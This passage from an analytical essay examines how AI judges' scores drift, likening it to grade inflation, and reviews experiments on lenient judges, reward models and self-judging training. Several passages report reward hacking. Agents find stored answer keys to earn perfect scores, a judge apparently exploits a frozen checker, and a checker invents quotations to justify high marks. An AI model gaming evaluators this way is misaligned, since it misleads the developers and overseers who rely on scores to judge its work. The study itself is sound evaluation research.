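The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. If every score goes up by c, the mean also goes up by c and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change.

The rise can even differ between questions. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the objectives it studies allow a different constant for each prompt, so training would lead to the same model even if the average reward on any question changed. A judge can therefore be generous to poems and strict with proofs without harming this kind of training. Universities lack this protection because students can move to the generous departments, whereas a model in training does not choose its questions.

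### What happens at the top of the scale

The cancellation fails once scores reach the maximum. Suppose four answers to one question score 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of ten, and the judge then becomes two points more generous. The scores become 8, 9, 10 and 10, so they no longer show which of the top two answers is better.

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11 (if the scale had no top) | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
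| 8, 9, 10, 10 (on a ten-point scale) | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 |

With the ceiling, training no longer favours the best answer over the second best. It reinforces the second-best answer twice as strongly as before and the best answer a third less strongly.

If every answer in a group gets a 10, the model learns nothing from that group because the scores don't differ. This can happen without any drift if the judge was too lenient from the start. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge gave its top score to 573 of 600 logged answers. If that rate applied independently to each answer, about 69 percent of groups of eight would receive only top scores.

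Groups with one lower score cause a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions whose scores hardly vary. If seven answers get a 10 and one gets a 9, the 9 has an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages that answer. This may be right if the judge found a real flaw, but the missing point could equally be noise.

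Compression can affect reward models in a similar way. *UltraFeedback* (2023) trained one on an AI judge's scores, using a pairwise loss that requires a larger reward gap between two answers when their scores are further apart. Adding two points to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, but bunching the scores at the top shrinks them, and a tie gives the reward model no preferred answer to learn from.

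Leniency does not cancel out in training if it favours some answers to a question over others. Suppose the best answer scores 9 and another scores 7, but the judge adds two points to the second because it is long. The two answers now tie, and training teaches the model to write longer answers.

### Where the level of scores matters

A uniform rise in scores matters whenever someone compares a score with a fixed number. In the example with four answers, a developer who keeps only answers that score at least 8 as training data would have kept two before the rise and all four after it. If a model must average 8 to qualify for release, it fails with its original average of 7.5 and passes with 9.25, although its answers are the same.

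Fixed thresholds of this kind are common. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) converts five scores, each between 1 and 5, into a pass or fail verdict. One of its five judges gave higher average scores than the other four on every criterion. A developer who switched to that judge without changing the threshold would probably see more passes even if the service had not improved.

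| Change in the judge | Training within groups of answers | Pass marks, data filters and release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise equally, below the top | No effect | More answers pass |
| Scores bunch at the top | The best answers no longer stand out | More answers pass, and a higher pass mark cannot separate the best |
| More lenient on some questions | No effect unless scores reach the top | Easy-marked topics take up more of the filtered data |
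| More lenient towards some answers to the same question | The model learns whatever the judge favours | Answers pass for the wrong reasons |

Filtering training data by a judge's scores creates a problem similar to students switching to courses with easier grading. If the judge marks poems generously, the filter lets in more poems than it should, and the next model trains on a different mix of subjects.

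A uniform rise in scores may be most likely in release decisions, where it also does the most harm, because developers have the most reason to welcome leniency there.

### Keeping the old grader

A developer who has saved an AI judge's weights, prompt and settings can run the same judge again years later, whereas a professor who began teaching in 2005 can't mark an essay today exactly as they would have then. The judge's scores may still vary between runs, because language models usually choose words partly at random. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the rank correlation between two passes by the same version was 0.68 to 0.82 for most judges. But the developer can average the scores from several runs. A developer who rents a judge from another company has less control, since the provider may change or withdraw it.

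Comparing two judges on the same stored answers can also reveal small shifts quickly. Suppose the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of one point from answer to answer. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.03, so a shift of 0.1 points is easy to detect. An instructor who compares one class of 30 students with the next gets a much less precise estimate.

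In *Who Drifted*, the common practice of running a significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed. The paper instead uses a test designed for continuous monitoring.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges had difficulty with answers from models newer than those they were trained on, but relatively little with answers from older models. Using a new judge to mark old answers is therefore a safer check than using an old judge to mark new ones. An old judge might score a new model's good answers too low.

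Human labels on the stored answers help show which judge is closer to human opinion. But people's standards may also change, as they seemed to in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, and stored labels reflect only the standards at the time of labeling. If a new judge disagrees with them, it may have become more lenient, or it may have followed a change in human opinion.

AI evaluators also turn over much faster than faculty. A university replaces its professors a few at a time, so strict older colleagues work alongside newcomers for years, while a developer can replace every copy of a judge in an afternoon. The twenty rounds of training that added a point to the scores would take five years at one round a quarter, or less than five months at one a week. But the developer can restore the old judge in an afternoon, whereas Princeton's faculty took ten years to try a grading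 target and give it up.

### Remedies that carry over

Some universities bring in examiners from elsewhere. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) did the equivalent with two AI evaluators, each of which assessed only models trained on the other's verdicts. This prevents a model from getting high marks just for learning one evaluator's quirks, but it offers little protection if both evaluators have become lenient in the same way.

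*AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, offers a counterpart to grading on a curve. It can put all of a group's answers in one prompt and require the judge to rank them strictly. Its documentation recommends this over separate scores as a better signal for GRPO. Ranking reduces score compression, but like Harvard's cap on A's, it doesn't show how good the group is overall, since a group of poor answers gets the same ranks as a group of excellent ones.

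A developer can also make the test harder. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), a model adds a criterion to the rubric when the existing ones miss a clear failure and cannot separate two answers. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) also deactivates criteria. A new criterion enters the rubric only if it catches a failed attempt, and an established one becomes dormant if it catches problems in fewer than 5 percent of cases for three rounds in a row. These methods keep the judge able to distinguish between good answers, but they deliberately change the standard, so a score of 8 means something different after the revision. To compare scores from before and after, the developer has to re-mark some old answers with the new rubric.

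The right repair depends on what has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* describes a judge's score as

score = g(w·z + b),

where z is its assessment of each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, b is general leniency and g converts the result to the scale. If only b has moved, the developer can correct the scores with a formula. If w has changed, some answers have swapped places and the developer needs to score them again. If g has become so flat that nearly everything gets the same mark, the developer should not use the judge. The paper estimates that about 200 scores on stored answers are enough to tell these cases apart.

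### Six predictions

A precedent is useful here only if evidence could contradict what it predicts, so each of these predictions comes with an observation that would count against it.

1. When developers train judges on earlier verdicts and tend to select the generous ones, later judges will give higher marks to a fixed set of old answers. The prediction fails if those marks stay level or fall over several generations.

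2. Judges of the same generation will agree with one another about as well after the rise as before it, at least until scores bunch at the top. If their agreement falls as their scores rise, the shift is not a shared one, and developers could use disagreement as an alarm.

3. If the rise continues on a scale with a maximum, top scores will become more common and the judge will get worse at separating excellent answers from good ones. It would count against this if the average on the fixed set kept climbing towards the maximum while the judge separated them as well as ever. Finding many top scores would not confirm drift, since a judge can be that generous from the beginning.

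4. Scores will rise steadily only where something keeps pushing them up. Chains of judges that copy one another without favouring generous verdicts should wander in both directions. The prediction is wrong if many separate chains of this kind all drift upwards. It also implies that judges whose scores decide releases should drift upwards more than judges that only supply training rewards. Replacing a judge is not a push in itself, and the replacements in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* moved scores in both directions.

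5. Developers will be able to tell a more lenient judge from better answers only by using a fixed reference, such as stored answers or an objective test. A monitoring method that saw only current answers and current scores, and still reliably identified the cause in a blind trial, would refute this. When a shift affects all judges and all answers equally, no such method can exist, so the real test is whether actual shifts are uneven enough to leave traces.

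6. Forcing a judge to rank answers will restore some of the order that compression has hidden, but not the level. To test the first half, a researcher could take answers that all received top scores and compare the judge's forced ranking with careful human rankings. If they match no better than chance, ranking has only replaced ties with noise. To test the second half, the researcher could replace every answer with a slightly worse one in the same order. The prediction fails if the ranks alone reveal the decline.

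## What experiments on AI judges and reward models show

The six predictions concern drift like grade inflation, in which the judge's standard changes over time. Most experiments on AI judges study other reasons a score can be too high, such as a judge that was lenient from the start or a model that has learned to exploit a judge whose standard stays the same. Re-marking a stored set of old answers shows whether the standard has changed.

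| Kind of result | Old answers, marked again later | University counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was lenient from the start | Same marks, still too high | A teacher who has always given B's for C work |
| A model exploits a fixed judge | Same marks | Students who learn what one professor likes to read |
| The judge's standard moves | Different marks | A department that lowers its cut-off for an A |

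### Judges that were lenient from the start

An AI agent carries out tasks with software tools, and a judge that reads the agent's transcript can mistake a confident report for a finished job. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simulated customer-service tasks. A database showed whether the agent had done what the customer asked, but the judge saw only the transcript. With generic criteria, the judge passed 17.3 percent of failed attempts. The researchers then had a program repeatedly rewrite the criteria and keep the version that agreed best with known outcomes. With the new criteria, the judge passed 11.5 percent.

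The paper describes this as roughly half as many, but it is only a third fewer, and the difference of three attempts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.248). The study is better evidence that the leniency exists than that rewriting the criteria fixes it. A judge can also get better at ranking while its scores become less accurate. In a simulated shopping task, the new criteria ranked attempts slightly better than the generic ones (a rank correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.37), but their scores were slightly further from the true ones.

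AI judges of software also tend to be generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of using AI judges at work, mostly to review contracts. One judge rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and was typically off by about a point. It gave too much credit for descriptive names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that a reader can find only by working out what the code does when it runs.

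The evidence for this leniency is mostly indirect. Human engineers rated only 15 of the 54 collections of code, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the other 39. For most of the collections, then, "too generous" means more generous than another model. Wahi admits this and calls it an example of the problem the paper is about.

In *Correct Is Not Enough*, the judge that gave almost every logged answer its top score was marking plans. One model wrote a plan for solving a problem, and a second model, which never changed, followed it. The reward for the plan was

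reward = 0.5V + 0.5su,

where V is the score of the final solution, s is the judge's mark for the plan, from 0 to 1, and u is how much the plan raised the second model's success rate compared with having no plan. The judge's marks averaged 0.99. With s so close to 1, the formula becomes roughly 0.5V + 0.5u, and the judge adds almost nothing to the ranking of plans for the same problem.

*Correct Is Not Enough* reports that the two models in this experiment solved 51.5 percent of coding problems after training with the judge, 54.9 percent when a specially trained reward model marked the plans, and 52.3 percent when the reward depended only on the final solution. Since the models failed on about half the problems, it is unlikely that nearly every plan deserved full marks.

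It is less clear why using the judge gave slightly worse results than giving plans no marks at all. The researchers estimated u from only three attempts with each plan, which made it noisy. They also did not try a version with s fixed at 1, so the loss could have come from the noise or from the judge's few lower marks. The reward model, by contrast, separated plans well. In a test on mathematics problems, it scored sound reasoning above flawed reasoning in 99 percent of pairs. However, the researchers had inserted the flaws deliberately, which may have made them easier to spot than natural ones.

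Judges can also look reliable in tests and still fail at the comparisons developers care about. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges agreed poorly with people when comparing systems that performed similarly. The usual tests of judges include systems that are far apart, which are much easier to rank. Suppose a judge's average score for each system has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The judge will almost always rank two systems correctly if they are 20 points apart, but only 59 percent of the time if they are one point apart. Developers usually compare a new model with the one just before it, so the difference is often small.

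### Models that exploit a judge that stays the same

Quinn and colleagues summarise early research on over-optimised reward models, which described how scores and true quality diverge as optimisation pressure grows. Wahi gives an example from 2026 in which agents found stored answer keys and got perfect scores, while their true success rate was 68 percent. The scoring rule had not changed, just as a professor's standard does not change when students find the answer key to an exam and raise the average.

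In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes a slower process in search engines and systems that write answers from documents. Researchers first check an AI judge against people and find that it ranks existing systems well. Developers then build the same judge into new systems, for example to choose which documents to use or to filter training data. The new systems are often better by human standards too, but the judge is now partly grading its own choices, so its scores no longer show how much better they are.

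Dietz compares this to treating the top 20 results of BM25, an older search formula, as the definition of a relevant document. BM25 would then get a perfect score whether or not it was the best way to search. Dietz reports no new experiment in this position paper, but cites studies of both the genuine improvements and the unreliable scores.

Dietz also expects judges to become unable to distinguish between the best systems once those systems satisfy everything the judge can check. The systems' scores would then bunch at the top even if the judge never changed.

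Dietz recommends collecting new human judgements of current systems in every round of development. Stored answers cannot replace these judgements, because they can show that a judge still marks old work as it used to, but not that it accurately judges systems built around its preferences.

### A judge marked by its own copy

The best evidence of a moving standard comes from *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a judge without using human verdicts as rewards. The judge reads a question, an answer and a list of rules the answer should follow. For each rule, it gives its reasoning and a YES or NO verdict. It evaluates the same answer eight times, a checker scores each evaluation, and training favours the highest-scoring ones. The checker is a copy of the judge, updated after every training step, so any change in the judge also changes how the checker scores the next evaluations.

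The experiment compared two designs. In one, the checker answered YES or NO for each rule, depending on whether the judge had decided it correctly, and the reward was the share of YES answers. In the other, the checker gave the whole evaluation a single score from 0 to 4.

During training, both judges repeatedly marked the same 100 answers, for which people had verified the right verdicts. The table shows what happened between steps 10 and 100.

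| | Checker says YES or NO | Checker gives a score from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Judge's verdicts that were YES | 73.0% → 79.1% | 70.7% → 69.5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 72.9% → 73.0% | 72.4% → 78.7% |
| Change in correct YES verdicts, per 100 verdicts | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Change in mistaken YES verdicts, per 100 verdicts | +3.0 | −3.8 |

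The last two rows follow from the two above them, provided that both rates cover the same verdicts. Each additional correct YES raises both the share of YES verdicts and the accuracy. Each additional mistaken YES raises the share but lowers the accuracy. Therefore

change in correct YES = (change in YES + change in accuracy) / 2,

change in mistaken YES = (change in YES − change in accuracy) / 2.

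With the YES-or-NO checker, the judge approved more good work and, almost equally, more bad work, as it would with a lower cut-off. The wording of the rules and the answers being judged had not changed. With the numerical checker, the judge approved more good work and less bad work. The reward rose less with the numerical checker, so a developer who watched only the reward would have wrongly preferred the YES-or-NO checker.

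Liu and colleagues explain the difference by writing the checker's score as

S = aU + bB + ε,

where U is the quality of the judge's reasoning, B is its inclination to say YES, ε is noise, and a and b determine how much each of the two contributes. When judge and checker both answer YES or NO, training one to say YES more often has the same effect on the other, because they share their weights. A numerical score breaks that link, or at least weakens it.

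The checker must have given higher scores to evaluations with more YES verdicts, because a tendency to favor YES that raised all scores equally would cancel out in training and leave the judge unchanged. The researchers infer this difference in scoring from the results and did not measure it separately. The comparison is also small. The paper reports one run of each design, and the 100 answers come with about 250 rules, so a rise of 6 percentage points corresponds to about 15 rules.

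### When the better design goes too far

The numerical checker did not keep the judge on course indefinitely. Liu and colleagues trained their main judge, a small language model called Qwen3.5-9B, for 200 steps. They followed its progress with an index that combines the judge's accuracy A with the checker's average error e, measured as a fraction of the four-point scale:

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3.

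The checker's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, each of which can be wrong. This index uses human verdicts, but the reward does not.

| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hard rules used for monitoring | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all rules for the same questions | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
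| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| Checker's average error, in points | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| V, calculated from the first and fifth rows | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

(The accuracies in the comparison of the two designs are higher than those in the first row here, so the paper probably calculated them differently.)

After step 130, the judge kept improving on the hard rules but got worse at almost everything else, and the checker got worse at marking it. The researchers describe the checker's late output as too lenient. It gave scores of 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning, so the scores barely separated the eight evaluations. It also sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score.

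This resembles grade inflation followed by compression, but the paper describes the leniency without measuring it. The average error would rise whether the checker had become too generous or too harsh. Unreadable scores, which became more common late in training, also raise the average because they are counted as badly wrong. The decline was much smaller in the two other models the researchers trained, one of which they stopped after 75 steps.

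Freezing the checker did not solve the problem. With a frozen copy of the original model as checker, the judge's accuracy on medical answers rose from 82.5 percent to 85.0 percent at its best checkpoint, then fell to 76.0 percent by the end. The decline looks like the judge exploiting a fixed checker, though the study did not examine what the judge had learned. With a larger frozen model as checker, medical accuracy stayed near 80 percent.

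Liu and colleagues conclude that a checker should improve along with the judge, but their results are mixed. At the best checkpoints, the judge whose checker kept updating did better than the one with a larger, frozen checker on hard rules and medical answers, but worse on summaries and on choosing between two answers.

### One model as student and judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, trained a single model to write questions, answer them and judge the results. The judge's instructions limit an answer with any factual or logical error to 3 out of 10 and reserve scores of 8 or more for flawless answers. The model earns a reward for answers that score well and for good questions that are difficult, meaning their answers score badly.

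As a judge, though, the model earns a reward only for giving its score in a readable format, not for being generous or accurate. Its standard could still shift, because the judge shares its weights with the model that writes and answers the questions. If steady inflation requires steady pressure in one direction, this judge might become stricter or more lenient, but it has no obvious reason to become more lenient every round.

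In the best version, the model's average on 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 59.9 percent. The researchers measured this improvement using outside tests of the model's code and a different model that had the correct answers, so the result did not depend on the judge's own standard. When they stopped training the model as a judge, the average was 57.2 percent. This suggests training all three roles helps, but it does not show whether the judge's standard changed.

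Chen and colleagues do not report whether the judge marked the same answers differently by the end of training. Scores during training cannot show this, because higher scores could come from better answers or a more lenient judge, just as more A's could come from better work or easier grading. The researchers could find out by having the first and last versions of the judge mark the same stored answers.

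### Selection can also lower the marks

An automated search for better judges can lower their standard or raise it, depending on what the search rewards. In an early prototype, Wahi let a program rewrite the code-quality judge's instructions and keep whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, so the software that collected the ratings filled in a 3 every time. The original judge had given mostly 4s and 5s, which were too high, so the constant 3s reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program adopted the broken judge.

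Suppose people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge never puts a worse program above a better one, but its average error is 1.5. Giving every program a 3 would produce an average error of only 0.5 without showing which programs are better. Comparing a judge with stored human ratings can therefore mislead a developer who looks only at the average error. The developer also needs to check that the judge still gives different marks to good and bad work.

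The stored ratings also have to be right. In another of Wahi's cases, a wrong label led the program to delete correct compliance rules so that the output would match that label.

### Replacing the judge

A standard can also move when developers replace the judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* compared judges trained on answers from older, weaker models with judges trained on answers from newer, stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42 to 50 percent. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to choose the correct one. The researchers made nine judges of each kind by training three language models in three ways each.

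Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The judges had not changed, so this is not drift. Some of the drop may be because strong models' wrong answers are harder to recognise. But judges trained on newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same material, so outdated training caused at least part of the drop.

The comparison on older answers is more like re-marking an old essay. The new judges' accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of the old judges, so they were about as good at recognising the better of two old answers.

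The test does not measure leniency, because equal generosity to both answers leaves the winner unchanged. The researchers also trained every judge with known correct answers, whereas the danger in an evaluator pipeline comes from judges trained on earlier judges' verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* compared old and new judges' marks for the same proposals, but the new judges were ordinary product updates, not models trained on the old judges' generous verdicts.

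None of these experiments had several generations of judges, each trained on the verdicts of the one before, mark the same stored set of answers. Such a test would be the equivalent of the repeated science exams at the liberal arts college. A researcher could run two chains of judges, training one on the more generous of its predecessor's verdicts and the other on verdicts picked at random. Every generation in both chains would mark the same answers. Those answers would have to stay out of the training data, because most judges in the study of replaced judges did better on questions they had seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, even when the answers were new.

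### How the predictions fare

None of the results contradict the six predictions, mostly because few of the results really test any of them. The experiment with two judges provides the strongest test. One judge approved more of the same answers over time, which fits the first prediction, that judges grow more lenient when training favours generous verdicts. The other judge, whose design weakened the preference for YES, did not become more lenient over the same period. This fits the prediction that leniency rises steadily only under steady pressure.

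This support is limited because it comes from two short training runs, and the evidence that the checker favoured YES is the same rise that this preference is supposed to explain. A stronger experiment would measure the checker's preference before training and test whether it predicts how far the judge moves.

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judges trained on generous verdicts give higher marks to old answers | Supported within one training run, untested across generations | With the YES-or-NO checker of Liu and colleagues, approvals of the same answers rose by 6 percentage points |
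| 2. Judges of one generation still agree with one another after the rise | Untested | No experiment measured agreement before and after a shared rise |
| 3. A continued rise makes top scores common and hides differences | Untested | The judge in *Correct Is Not Enough* was not shown to have changed, and nobody measured the late leniency in *RECURSE* |
| 4. Scores rise steadily only where something pushes them up | Supported by one comparison, untested for release decisions | Approvals rose under one design and fell slightly under the other |
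| 5. Only a fixed reference can tell leniency from better answers | Untested | The reward alone failed to do so in *RECURSE*, but nobody has tried other methods in a blind trial |
| 6. Forced ranking restores the order of answers but not their level | Untested | Quinn and colleagues found that ranking and level can move apart, but did not force the judge to rank |
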